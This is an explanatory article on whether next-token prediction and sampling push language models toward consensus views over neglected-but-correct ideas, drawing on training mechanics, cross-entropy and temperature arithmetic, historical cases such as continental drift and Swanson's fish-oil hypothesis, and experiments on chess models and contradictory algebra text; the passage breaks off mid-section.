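# Whether next-token prediction pulls language models toward consensus views and away from neglected-but-correct ideas

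## What the question asks, and how language models are trained

A language model is a computer program that produces text. Developers build one by running an enormous quantity of human writing through a neural network and adjusting the network until it predicts well how each passage continues. Assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude began this way. People ask them about medicine, economics and history, and scientists have started to ask them for hypotheses. This has led to a worry that when most people who wrote about a question took the same side, a model trained to predict their writing may repeat that side and pass over a correct idea that few people hold.

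To judge the worry, one needs to know roughly how the training works and to specify what sort of neglected idea one means, because ideas are neglected for different reasons and a model that misses one sort may do well with another.

### Prediction and sampling

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining. Software cuts the training text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The model takes in a stretch of text, often thousands of tokens long, and returns a probability distribution over the next token, which gives every token in its vocabulary a number, and these numbers sum to 1. After "The cat sat on the" it might give 0.4 to "mat", 0.1 to "floor", and the rest to thousands of other tokens. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal settings slightly so that the token that actually came next would have received a higher probability. This reduces a penalty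 equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. Trillions of these predictions produce a base model, which has had no training except next-token prediction.

The training procedure does not test whether a sentence is true. Suppose that 90 of every 100 texts that answer some question give answer A, the other ten give answer B, and nothing earlier in the text hints at which is coming. The best forecast is 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, whichever is right. Usually, though, the earlier text does contain a hint. If the passage comes from a journal run by supporters of B, then B is the likely continuation, so a good predictor has to learn who holds which view and how they argue for it.

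Predicting text also takes more than counting opinions. A model that can add will predict "eighteen" after "nine plus nine makes" in an arithmetic book, even if it has never seen that sum. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, distinguishes the objective used to train a model from the mechanism that training produces. It cites work at Anthropic on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Claude represents its position in the line as a helix in a six-dimensional space and rotates such shapes to compare quantities, which is nothing like consulting a table of word frequencies. The essay also points out that evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet people do sums without thinking about reproduction. This is a fair reply to anyone who infers from the training objective alone that a model can't reason, but a weaker one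 to the worry about consensus, because pretraining rewards even a sophisticated mechanism for predicting what people write, including their mistakes.

To generate text, the software draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. A setting called temperature (T) changes the probabilities before each draw. The software raises each one to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. At temperature 1, the example is unchanged, with 90% for A and 10% for B. At 0.5, the software squares the probabilities, which gives A 98.8% and B 1.2% after rescaling. At 2, the split is 75% to 25%. As the temperature approaches zero, the draw approaches greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the most likely token and B never appears.

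So a model can learn the exact proportions of opinion and still give the majority answer nearly every time if the temperature is set low. Setting it high is a crude remedy because the formula depends only on probability. A high temperature makes B more likely, but it does the same for every other unlikely continuation, including misspellings and nonsense.

### What later training adds

A base model continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on training methods, calls this "knowledge without behavior". Post-training supplies the behaviour, usually in several steps. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented model, lists pretraining, midtraining and an extension to longer texts, followed by fine-tuning on example answers, preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

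Midtraining is still prediction, but on more carefully chosen text. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it typically uses 100 to 500 billion tokens, weighted towards mathematics, science and code, and is meant to teach habits such as checking a result or backing out of a dead end. The guide cites an experiment, OctoThinker, in which the same reinforcement learning recipe produced strong gains on Qwen, which had seen plenty of reasoning in midtraining, but failed on Llama, which had not. Fine-tuning on example answers also trains the model to imitate text, in this case responses that people wrote to show what a good answer looks like.

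Training on human preferences has a different objective from next-token prediction. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes how developers collect people's judgements of which answers are better, train a second model (the reward model) to score answers as those people would, and then adjust the language model towards answers that score highly. Other reinforcement learning does not rely on human preferences. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using only prompts whose answers a program could mark right or wrong, partly because a reward model's errors might otherwise have overwhelmed the training signal. This works for code and many mathematical problems, but open-ended answers have no exact check, so *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published post-training recipe, uses a reward model for them.

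These methods can push in opposite directions. A reward model trained on human judgments may score an answer highly because it sounds familiar to the judges. Preference training is also one suspected cause of mode collapse, in which a model's outputs concentrate on a few typical answers. A program that grades proofs gives an unfashionable proof the same credit as a fashionable one, but no such program exists for most contested claims in medicine or history.

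How far any of this can take a model beyond its pretraining is disputed. *What Broke & Why* calls reinforcement learning "a sculptor, not a source" because it cannot reward an attempt that the model never makes. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, similarly describes preference training as reweighting behaviour that the model could already produce. The sculptor claim is too strong if taken literally, since each round of training changes which attempts the model makes next, and many small steps might lead to answers that the base model would almost never have produced. Still, an idea that has almost no probability at the start is at a disadvantage.

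Commercial assistants provide only indirect evidence about next-token prediction, because prediction is only part of their training. An assistant might give the orthodox answer because of the pretraining text, the preferences of the human judges or a low sampling temperature. If it produces a correct result that experts had missed, the cause may be reinforcement learning with a checker. Base models, and small models that researchers train to study the question, provide more direct evidence.

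### Three kinds of neglected idea

The consensus view on a question is the position that most relevant texts or experts take at a given time. A neglected-but-correct idea is a correct idea that few people hold, or that nobody has stated, at that time.

Continental drift is the standard example of a *stated minority view*, an idea that appears in the available texts, but rarely. The German scientist Alfred Wegener proposed in January 1912 that the continents had once formed a single landmass and moved apart, and expanded the proposal into a book in 1915. Most geologists rejected it, chiefly because nobody knew of a force that could move a continent. A few, such as the English geologist Arthur Holmes, defended it. By 1967 most of the profession had accepted its successor, plate tectonics. If a model were pretrained on the geology texts available in 1940, its training data would include Wegener's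 idea many times, often in passages written to refute it.

A *derivable idea* follows from what existing texts contain, though none of them states it. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, published the argument that fish oil might help patients with Raynaud's disease, in which cold makes the blood vessels of the fingers go into spasm. He had read two unrelated sets of medical articles. According to *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*, one set associated Raynaud's disease with thick blood and a tendency of the platelets to clump, and the other reported that a component of fish oil reduces both. Nobody had connected the two. In an essay published by the OECD, Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues use Swanson's term for such cases, "undiscovered public knowledge". In the general pattern they describe, one article asserts that A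 affects B and another that B affects C, so anyone who reads both can infer a link from A to C.

Another kind is the *evidence-dependent idea*, which nobody can support without observations that the texts lack. An example from the later history of drift is the idea, now held by geologists, that new sea floor forms along mid-ocean ridges and moves away on either side. The decisive support came from magnetic surveys, made with devices developed in the Second World War to find submarines, which revealed parallel stripes of alternating magnetic polarity across the ocean floor. The stripes exist because crust forming at a ridge takes on the direction of the Earth's magnetic field, which reverses from time to time. Holmes had suggested as early as 1931 that slow currents in the mantle carry the continents, but nobody could have discovered the stripes by rereading the literature of that time.

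A real case can fit more than one of these categories. Swanson inferred his second well-known link, between magnesium and migraine, from eleven indirect connections, but a few papers had already stated it outright. *Literature-based Resurrection of Neglected Medical Discoveries* (Swanson, 2011) describes a 1973 German article which reported that magnesium injections ended migraine attacks in ten patients. Other authors cited that article twice in fifteen years. In the decade after Swanson drew attention to it and two similar papers, the three together received about 57 citations.

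The distinction matters because each kind of idea requires something different from a model. A model only has to retain a stated minority view through training and reproduce it. A derivable idea requires inference, and someone or something has to pick it out from everything else that could be derived. Failing to establish an evidence-dependent idea is hardly a defect of next-token prediction, since a person with the same library would fail too. The most one could ask for is a good guess and a proposal for the experiment that would test it.

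### Novel, unpopular and correct

Novelty, unpopularity and correctness are separate properties of an idea, though discussions of originality in language models tend to treat them as if they went together. The fish oil link was novel in 1986 but not especially unpopular, because nobody had an opinion about it. Continental drift was no longer novel in 1930, but it was unpopular. The Italian geologist Roberto Mantovani argued in 1889 and 1909 that the continents were once joined, and he thought they had separated because the Earth was expanding with heat. He was right that they were once joined but wrong about the expansion, and both were minority views.

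An idea described as correct may be only partly right, or still unproven. Wegener was right that the continents move, but wrong about the force that moves them, and his estimate of their speed was about a hundred times too high. The evidence for Swanson's fish oil hypothesis is weaker than its fame suggests. Researchers at Albany Medical College gave fish oil or olive oil to 32 patients and reported in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) that the median time before an attack in the cold rose from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes in the fish oil group. The benefit appeared in patients with the primary form of the condition but not in those with the secondary form. Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, took the trial as support for his method. *The efficacy of complementary and alternative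 medicine* (2009) pooled the trials then available, three of them on fatty acids, and found no significant effect for any of the nutritional supplements studied, though it rated most of the trials as poor. The evidence for the magnesium link is a little stronger. *Magnesium in Migraine Prophylaxis*, a systematic review, grades it "possibly effective". Swanson showed that a hypothesis worth testing can lie unstated in published work, but that doesn't settle whether fish oil helps.

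Most minority ideas are wrong, partly because when several minority positions on a question contradict one another, at most one can be right. Unstated ideas are even less likely to be right because there are so many of them. Swanson counted over 300 million possible pairings of a disease with a substance in the index terms of medical literature, and presumably very few of those substances help with the disease they are paired with. Requiring an indirect connection still leaves many candidates. When *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* ranked everything that shared connections with Raynaud's disease but wasn't directly linked to it, fish oil came 1,025th. Smalheiser and colleagues describe a trade-off in which, other things being equal, hypotheses further from current knowledge are more surprising but less likely to be true.

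Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the consensus is right on 90 of 100 questions, and that the truth on each of the other ten is one of five minority positions. A model that always repeats the consensus scores 90. If it instead dissents on 20 questions picked at random, choosing a minority position at random each time, its expected score falls to 72.4, because on average it loses 18 correct answers and gains only 0.4. A model would benefit from recognizing the ten questions the consensus gets wrong and knowing which minority position is right on each, but not from simply disagreeing more often.

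### Learned, said by default, drawn out

Whether language models favour the consensus is really three questions. What has the model learned? What does it say by default, to a plain question with no instruction to look for alternatives? And what can someone draw out of it with other prompts, many samples or a search? A model trained on the geology of 1940 might reply that the continents are fixed and yet write a competent defence of Wegener on request. Its default answer would then be a poor guide to its learning. (The request, of course, gives the game away. Someone who asks for Wegener's case already knows that there is one.)

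The three can differ even on plain matters of fact. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three openly available models about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a given book or who was married to whom. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question at temperature 1 and sorted them into correct and incorrect. They measured knowledge as the share of correct-incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scored higher, and they scored the answers in two ways. For "external" knowledge, they used the model's token probabilities. For "internal" knowledge, they used a simple classifier trained to recognise correct answers from the model's intermediate computations. Internal knowledge exceeded external knowledge by 40% on average, though the gap varied from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts, even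 though the classifier ranked it above every wrong one.

That would be the worst case for a neglected truth, because the model would contain it but sampling would practically never produce it. The result supports only limited conclusions, however. The answers were obscure facts that nobody disputes, and the classifier had learned from some 2,000 other questions whose answers the researchers already knew. Such known answers are rarely available where the consensus itself may be mistaken. The three models had also gone through post-training, so next-token prediction may not be the cause of the gap.

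*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) avoids that last complication in a smaller experiment, using a model of classical Chinese trained only on next-token prediction. The model's perplexity, the usual measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model, was 2.39 times higher for invented historical events than for real ones, so it had learned something about which events took place. Its writing did not reflect this knowledge. It used more expressions of doubt on questions it could answer than on those it could not, apparently because such expressions are a stylistic convention in classical texts.

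## Theoretical arguments about what predictive training rewards

### A model trained on the library of 1633

In *Theory Is All You Need*, the management scholars Felin and Holweg argue that a language model can get at the truth only through how often people make a claim, so its correct answers are a by-product of correct claims being common. As an example, they consider a model trained on everything written up to 1633, when the Roman Inquisition convicted Galileo for defending the view that the Earth moves around the Sun. They think the model's answers would have favoured the geocentric view. Most astronomers since Aristotle had put the Earth at the centre, Ptolemy's geometry predicted the movements of the planets well, and textbooks such as Sacrobosco's had repeated it for centuries. The data might include Copernicus's book of 1543, but geocentric texts would vastly outnumber it. Felin and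 Holweg also argue that the model could not tell Galileo apart from the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who wrote that the stars and planets influence human fates, and they expect that its answers would sooner have supported Brahe's astrology than Galileo's astronomy.

Felin and Holweg base this on what they call data-belief asymmetry, which means holding a belief that goes beyond the available evidence or against it. They argue that new knowledge depends on this asymmetry, though psychologists usually treat it as a bias. Their main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no flying bird weighs more than about 50 pounds and concluded that human flight was impossible. On their argument, anyone who matched belief to the data would have agreed with him. Lord Kelvin also thought flying machines were impossible. In 1903 Samuel Langley's attempt failed, and the *New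 York Times* estimated that success would take between one and ten million years. The Wright brothers flew nine weeks after Langley's failure.

Felin and Holweg admit that they picked the example of the Wright brothers opportunistically, but their argument relies heavily on it. Many other people believed in flight against the evidence and built machines that never left the ground. By Felin and Holweg's own account, the Wrights differed because they broke the problem into lift, propulsion and steering and then ran experiments. This doesn't obviously require a belief out of proportion to the evidence, since someone who gave flight a one-in-twenty chance could still think it well worth building a glider. So the example supports the claim that discovery often needs new observations, which a model confined to existing text can't make. It gives less support to the claim that matching one's beliefs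 to the existing data stops one from looking for new observations.

The Galileo case is closer to the worry about consensus, because his view was already in print. But Felin and Holweg assume without argument that a model would favor whichever view appears in more texts. By 1633 the published record also included Galileo's telescope observations of Venus, which showed a full cycle of phases. That cycle is impossible in Ptolemy's system, though not in Brahe's, where the planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles the Earth. A model might or might not give those few pages more weight than the textbooks, and researchers have begun to train models only on old text to find out.

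### Good students

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, reached a similar conclusion from his own career. In *The Einstein AI model*, he describes himself as a straight-A student who could guess the exam questions in advance, but who was shocked to find that he was a mediocre researcher because he struggled to question what he had learned. He fears that current AI will turn out the same way. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had forecast something like a data centre full of Einsteins, but Wolf expects "a country of yes-men on servers". He contrasts this with Copernicus, who, in machine-learning terms, proposed that the Earth moves despite his entire training dataset.

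Wolf gives two explanations for this, only one of which concerns next-token prediction. Nolan (2025), in *AI is more likely to create a generation of ‘yes-men on servers’*, quotes him as saying that models are "just trying to predict the most likely thing", whereas great discoveries and works of art are seldom the most likely thing. The essay also attributes the problem to developers wanting compliant assistants and building them accordingly. If compliance is the main cause, the problem comes from post-training, and a different reward might correct it.

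Wolf sets a very high bar for originality. He expects AI to produce proofs that mathematicians will find more elegant than their own, but he regards these as excellent answers to other people's questions. By that standard, an Einstein-level breakthrough in the board game Go would be inventing the game itself. Plenty of neglected-but-correct ideas fall well below that bar. The idea that magnesium prevents migraine, if correct, was one of them, though it would not be revolutionary. Wolf suggests a fair test, which is to examine the questions and proposals a model generates about a recent discovery that could not have been in its training data. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a similar test using relativity.

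### Predicting every author

Both arguments depend on the assumption that a model trained on human writing can't do better than the people who wrote it. But Yudkowsky (2023) points out in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. For example, if a web page lists the products of pairs of large prime numbers, each followed by its two factors, the writer only had to multiply, but a model would have to factorise each product to predict what comes next. Factorising is far harder, and no model will manage it for large enough primes. Similarly, researchers write down the results they got, but a model that has seen only the methods section of their paper has to work out what the results would be. Predicting a writer's mistake requires modelling the writer well enough to anticipate it, but that doesn't make the model equally prone to the mistake.

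Some readers objected that a fact about the training task doesn't establish what sort of system training produces, and that the lowest possible loss is a poor guide to the loss a real network will reach. These are reasonable objections to Yudkowsky's title, but they don't refute the more modest claim that training still rewards better prediction beyond the level of the typical author, or even the best one.

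Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, defended a similar view in March 2023. In a conversation with Jensen Huang of Nvidia, transcribed as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he described training a network to predict the next word as a way of learning a model of the world. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to him that next-token prediction might match human performance but never surpass it, Sutskever replied that one could ask a good enough model what a person of great insight, wisdom and capability would do, even if no such person exists. He said the insight would come from the data of ordinary people, since a system that understood what produces their behaviour could extrapolate to a combination of traits that nobody has.

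Prediction can reward a model for being right when the consensus is wrong. Kepler's elliptical orbits gave better planetary positions than the older circular schemes, so a model that had worked out the ellipses would have had a lower loss on any later almanac of observed positions, however few astronomers accepted them. But this holds only for text that records what happened. When text records what people think, prediction rewards a model for matching their opinions, including the mistaken ones. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who plays an error-prone character without sharing the errors. In the same way, a model might contain the information that a consensus is mistaken and still lower its loss by continuing an orthodox textbook in the orthodox manner. The reply from difficulty is therefore mostly about what a model can learn, and it gives little reason to expect the model's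 default answer to depart from a mistaken consensus.

Sutskever's suggestion is about what someone could draw out of a model with the right prompt. Its weakness is that pretraining never scores answers given on behalf of a person who never wrote anything. The model might produce what an unusually wise person would say, or it might produce what ordinary people imagine a wise person would say. The training text contains far more of the latter.

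Felin and Holweg extend their criticism to theories that the brain is a prediction machine, arguing that such a brain would also be tied to its past. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that people are predictors of their next sensation at the same level of description at which a model is a predictor of tokens. If so, being a predictor doesn't rule out having new ideas, since people have them. But this theory of the brain is contested, and the comparison is imperfect because the world directly corrects a person's predictions, while a language model's predictions in pretraining are corrected by text that somebody wrote.

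### Einstein's jump

Predictive training rewards a better theory only where the accepted one makes errors. According to Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, in *LLMs can't jump*, Newton's theory was so accurate that it left almost no errors for general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, to correct. Experiments had confirmed to one part in a billion that an object's inertial mass, which resists acceleration, equals its gravitational mass, which determines its weight. The only known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers explained by supposing that an unseen planet, Vulcan, was pulling on Mercury. Zahavy argues that a system trained to reduce its errors would have had almost none to reduce, and so nothing to push it towards a new account of space and time. A system that preferred short descriptions might have kept Vulcan, since curved geometry complicates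 the description before simplifying it.

Zahavy uses the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's classification of reasoning. Induction draws a general rule from many cases, deduction works out what follows from given rules, and abduction proposes a new explanation for a surprising result. Einstein, in a letter to Maurice Solovine, pictured abduction as a jump from experience to axioms. His axiom was the equivalence principle, which says that acceleration and gravity have the same effects locally. He reached it by imagining that someone falling from a roof feels no gravity, and that someone in a closed box accelerating through empty space sees dropped objects fall to the floor as they do on Earth. Zahavy attributes this step to bodily imagination, which language models lack, and suggests that AI systems will need simulated physical worlds in which they can act.

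Zahavy concedes that a current model, given Einstein's physical assumptions, could plausibly derive the rest of the theory. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the right equations but dropped them because they wrongly thought the equations failed to reproduce Newton's law for weak gravity. Einstein took two years to recover, and Zahavy thinks a systematic search over assumptions could catch such an error. He also thinks a model could have noticed the underlying contradiction between the constant speed of light in Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism and the absolute time in Newton's mechanics. He limits his proposal to the physical sciences.

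These concessions weaken the argument from the missing error. If a model can find a contradiction between two well-confirmed theories, that contradiction is a reason to look for a third, even if the astronomical tables are accurate. Einstein wasn't following an error signal either. A language model admittedly lacks the reward more directly, because there was no statement of the equivalence principle to predict before Einstein had the idea in 1907. But that doesn't rule out a network reaching the idea by reasoning after training. Zahavy's remaining claim, that models can't come up with the right premise, has to be tested on particular models.

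In *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, Balani and Panda (August 2026) accept Zahavy's conclusion but reject his explanation. Their counterexample is Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter and radiation exchange energy only in units of E = hν, where ν is the frequency and h a new constant. On their account, Planck was responding to an absurdity in the mathematics, not imagining a physical experience such as falling. Classical physics implied that a warm body gives off infinite energy at high frequencies. They also report two earlier replies to Zahavy. Zheng-Xin replied that Einstein's route was not the only one, since Richard Feynman later reached the same equations from quantum field theory, largely by deduction. Michael Farmer replied that some abduction consists in recognising that two separately developed structures are the same, which a person can do with a diagram. The equivalence principle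 may be an example.

This seems right as an answer to the claim about embodiment, but the claim Balani and Panda put in its place is harder to accept. They propose that a system can adopt a truly new axiom only if it suffers a physical penalty for being wrong, and a larger one the more wrong it is. A language model with fixed weights fails this condition because it uses no more energy on a falsehood than on a truth. They derive the condition from the careers of Planck and Ludwig Boltzmann, and leave the tests they describe for later work. They also prove that the spread of a model's next-token probabilities depends only on its weights, the temperature and the preceding text. This is true, but the preceding text differs between an easy question and a hard one, so the theorem allows the spread to widen on hard questions. It hardly widened in experiments by Ahmed Gamal Eldin that they cite.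 The largest of three Llama models fell from 100% accuracy on familiar problems to 17% on unfamiliar ones, while the spread changed by 0.011 nats. This is a serious fault in those models, but it isn't evidence that every such model must have it.

Historians of physics also tend to tell Planck's story differently. They usually say he was responding to new measurements at long wavelengths, which the accepted formula got wrong, and that the "ultraviolet catastrophe" of infinite energy got its name about a decade later. If so, he had an error to work from and is a poor example of someone who changed the axioms without one.

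Balani and Panda also mention a doubt raised by Luciano Floridi and colleagues. Training text is full of finished theories and explanations, so a model can produce something that looks like a scientific hypothesis without having inferred it from anything. This matters less to someone looking for neglected ideas, because a correct idea is equally useful however the model produced it. But a model that produces the theory of relativity today gives no evidence that it could have inferred it, because its training text describes relativity many thousands of times.

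### What the loss function rewards

None of these arguments works out what the training objective does to a minority view, although the calculation is short. Take a question on which a share p of the relevant texts give answer B and the rest give answer A. If the model assigns B the probability q, then its average penalty, each time a text reaches the point of answering, is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

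Next-token prediction trains a model to minimize cross-entropy loss. If a share p of the texts express a view and the model gives that view probability q, the expected loss is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q). Its slope with respect to q is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only when q = p. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities match the shares in the texts, so a view that 10% of the texts express should keep a probability of 10%.

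Now suppose that a model lowers the probability of B to 1%. In the nine texts out of ten that give answer A, the loss falls from 0.105 to 0.010. In the tenth, it rises from 2.30 to 4.61. The average loss rises from 0.325 to 0.470, an increase of about 0.14 nats per occurrence (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). Cutting B to zero would make the loss infinite. The loss therefore penalises a model for exaggerating the majority's share, rather than rewarding it for siding with the majority.

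But the dissenters' 10% share is an average over contexts. If most answers to plain questions appear in encyclopedias and schoolbooks, and dissenters mostly write letters and polemics, then a perfectly trained model could give their view much less than 10% probability when asked a plain question. Its prediction would be accurate, but its answers would look like deference to authority.

If 10% of the training text on a question sided with Galileo, the loss would penalize a model for giving his view less than 10% probability, and it would protect the astrologers' share in the same way. A correct minority view gains an advantage only indirectly, when learning it helps the model predict other passages, as Kepler's ellipses would have helped it predict the planetary positions in an almanac.

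### From shares to answers

A minority view that survives training can still disappear at a low temperature. If we assume for now that temperature acts on whole answers, a setting of 0.5 cuts B from 10% to 1.2%, as in the earlier example. At 0.2, the odds of B against A fall from 1:9 to 1:59,049, and B's share is about 0.002%. Someone who asked the model the question a thousand times at that setting would have less than a 2% chance of seeing B even once. Wolf's remark about predicting the most likely thing describes low-temperature sampling much better than it describes training.

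Real software, though, applies temperature to one token at a time, not to whole answers. If everyone who holds B begins the answer with the same word, while the 90% who hold A are spread evenly over eighteen other opening words, then the opening of B is the most likely single token, at 10% against 5% for each of the others. A temperature of 0.2 raises its probability to 64%, and greedy decoding picks it every time, although nine in ten texts express A. So low temperature favours the most common wording at each step, which may not express the most common view. Usually it probably does, and low temperature may then favour the majority view even more strongly than the calculation for whole answers suggests, because supporters of an orthodoxy tend to share stock phrases and its critics often don't.

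### A majority vote among authors

Low temperature also has a benefit, which comes from the same mechanism. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove that a model can outperform every expert it imitates. In their setting, several experts respond to the same inputs, the training data records the response of an expert picked at random each time, and every response has a score. A model that minimises cross-entropy learns the average of the experts' probabilities. At temperature 1, its expected score is therefore the average of the experts' scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's.

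As the temperature approaches zero, the model gives the response with the highest average probability, which amounts to a majority vote among the experts (or a plurality vote, with more than two options). Zhang and colleagues show that if the winner of this vote scores higher than the best expert, so does the model at every temperature below some threshold. Their formula for temperature differs slightly from the usual one, but near zero both give the same response.

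One of their theorems concerns experts who each know one area and guess at random elsewhere. A small example shows why the vote helps. Ten authors answer a question with ten possible answers. One of them knows the answer and the other nine guess. The right answer gets a 19% share, with 10% from the author who knows and 9% from lucky guesses, while each wrong answer gets 9%. Under the usual formula, lowering the temperature to 0.2 raises the right answer's share to about 82%, even though only one author in ten knows the answer.

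To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained models with 50 million parameters on chess games from Lichess. The training text contained only each game's moves and outcome, without the rules, pictures of the board or the players' ratings. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish at three levels. With the temperature close to zero, the 1000 and 1300 models both played at a rating of around 1500, well above anyone in their training data. The 1500 model did not surpass the players it was trained on.

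The details fit the idea of a vote. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the 1000 model's average chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, only from 37.8% to 40.0%, but the gain was concentrated in a small number of positions, presumably those where weak players are liable to blunder in different ways. To explain why the 1500 model failed, Zhang and colleagues measured how varied the players' moves were in common positions, and found less variety in the stronger group. They suggest that a player rated 1000 plays rather like one rated 1500 who makes random slips, but that the same isn't true of players rated 1500 compared with those rated 2000. A vote among the stronger players can't remove the misconceptions they share.

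In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet published the arithmetic of majority votes on questions with two possible answers. If 101 people vote independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority is right about 2% of the time. Sampling at temperature 1 is like asking one of these people at random, which gives the right answer 60% or 40% of the time. Lowering the temperature to zero is like taking the vote, so the answer is almost always right in the first case and almost always wrong in the second. Developers rely on the first case when they draw many answers from one model and keep the most common one.

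Which of the two happens depends on how the errors are distributed. When the errors are scattered, the correct answer can be the most common one even if very few people give it, as in the example of the ten authors. But most astronomers in 1633 had learned the same system from the same books, so they were wrong in the same way. This is a coherent error, in which one consistent rule produces the false answers, so those answers agree with each other. If the nine ignorant authors in the example had used the same mistaken textbook, their answer would have had a probability of 90%, and a low temperature would have suppressed the tenth author's correct answer instead of favoring it.

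The theorem therefore gives little reason to hope that models will produce neglected ideas. The improvement comes from removing errors, and the winning response is always one the experts already gave some probability. Zhang and colleagues warn that their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't.

### What the mathematics leaves open

These results describe an ideal learner, which has unlimited data and can represent any pattern in it. A real network has limited capacity and can't represent every pattern. If a disputed question comes up a thousand times in a trillion tokens of text, cutting the probability the network assigns to the minority view from 10% to 1% raises the total loss by about 144 nats, which is negligible per token. A small network might well lower its loss more by using the same capacity to improve its grammar. The formula doesn't show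 which views a network loses first, or whether a true view with few supporters is easier to retain because it fits better with the rest of what the network has learned.

The voting calculation also assumes that the voters are independent, and texts rarely are. Sacrobosco's textbook summarised Ptolemy, and later authors drew on Sacrobosco. If a hundred texts descend in equal numbers from five independent authors, each with a 60% chance of being right, the majority of the texts is right only about 68% of the time, because there are in effect only five votes. The training loss counts every copy in full. Developers can delete nearly identical passages, but it is much harder to detect that fifty differently worded textbooks rest on one set of observations. A network could perhaps learn to discount copied testimony, as a good historian does, since knowing who copied whom helps predict text, but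 the loss doesn't require it to treat a copied claim as less likely to be true.

The largest gap in these arguments concerns questions that the training text doesn't settle. Zhang and colleagues assume that test inputs resemble training inputs, and say that explaining reasoning or new combinations would require dropping this assumption. (Their chess models did handle new positions, since most games are unlike any earlier game after about fifteen moves.) Two networks could have the same loss on every text available in 1633 and still give different answers to a question that nobody had asked by then, because one may have learned what astronomers tend to believe and the other how the planets move. Zahavy cites work by Keyon Vafa and colleagues in which models predicted their data well without recovering the structure that produced it, so a network that predicts astronomical texts well may not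 have learned how the planets move.

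## Experiments that train models on contradictory text

The theory leaves open how a real network handles a view that few texts express, and whether a true view has an advantage over an equally common false one. Researchers can study both questions by writing the training text themselves, so they know which statements are true and exactly how often each occurs.

### Right and wrong solutions to the same problems

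In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) generated 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. He put each problem into the training text twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. He then trained networks from scratch on this text, which was their only source of algebra.

In one version of the text, the errors are scattered, and each wrong solution contains its own unrelated slip. For example, a solution might simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of the correct 2x + 15. In another version, the error is coherent, and every wrong solution to a given type of problem follows the same false rule. One such rule multiplies only the first term in a bracket, which turns 3(2x + 5) into 6x + 5.

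To measure how strongly a network favors the correct solution to a problem, Krestnikov lists every wrong solution that his program could have generated, about twelve on average in the scattered version. He then calculates the correct solution's share of the total probability that the network gives to the correct solution and all the wrong ones. A network that only copied the frequencies in its training data would score 50%, since half of the training solutions to each problem were correct. Its score would be the same whether it gave the remaining probability to the one error it was trained on or spread it over all the possible errors.

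Earlier researchers usually compared the probability of the correct answer with that of a single wrong one, which exaggerates the preference for correct answers. Suppose a network gives 50% to the correct answer and 5% to each of ten wrong ones. The correct answer is ten times as likely as any one wrong answer, but the network is equally likely to answer correctly or incorrectly.

When the errors were scattered, networks of 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability, and 59.4% on a separate set of problems from a different generator. The older pairwise comparison put the correct solution ahead on 87.4% of problems. When the error was coherent, the correct solution got 48.8%, or 49.3% when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length. The false solutions were slightly shorter on average, and shorter strings tend to get higher probabilities. The correct solution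 therefore had a modest advantage over errors that disagreed with one another, but none over an error that followed a rule.

Networks of 3.5, 12 and 26 million parameters scored below 50% even against scattered errors, but this is weak evidence of a bias towards error because small networks assign some probability to answers that never occurred in training. After training on error-free text, the smallest size gave correct answers only 64.1% of the probability on a similar test, while the 86-million size gave them 99.7%. The contrast between the two kinds of error also appeared in larger networks, from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, which Krestnikov tested on problems that were not in their training data. The correct share was between 54.5% and 56.8% against scattered errors, and between 49.3% and 50.7% against a coherent error.

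When the 86-million-parameter networks wrote their own solutions with greedy decoding, they solved 52.8% of test problems after training with scattered errors, but only 35.5% after training with a coherent error. Some of this gap may come from the voting effect that Zhang and colleagues described, rather than from a higher probability for the correct answers.

### What Krestnikov withdrew

The first version of the paper made larger claims. In it, Krestnikov argued that training favours whichever set of answers can be compressed more. This should favour the truth, because a single correct theory generates all the correct answers, whereas a network has to memorise unrelated errors one by one. His main evidence came from texts that mixed several false rules. A 3.5-million-parameter network favoured the correct solution in 47% of pairs with one false rule and 79% with two.

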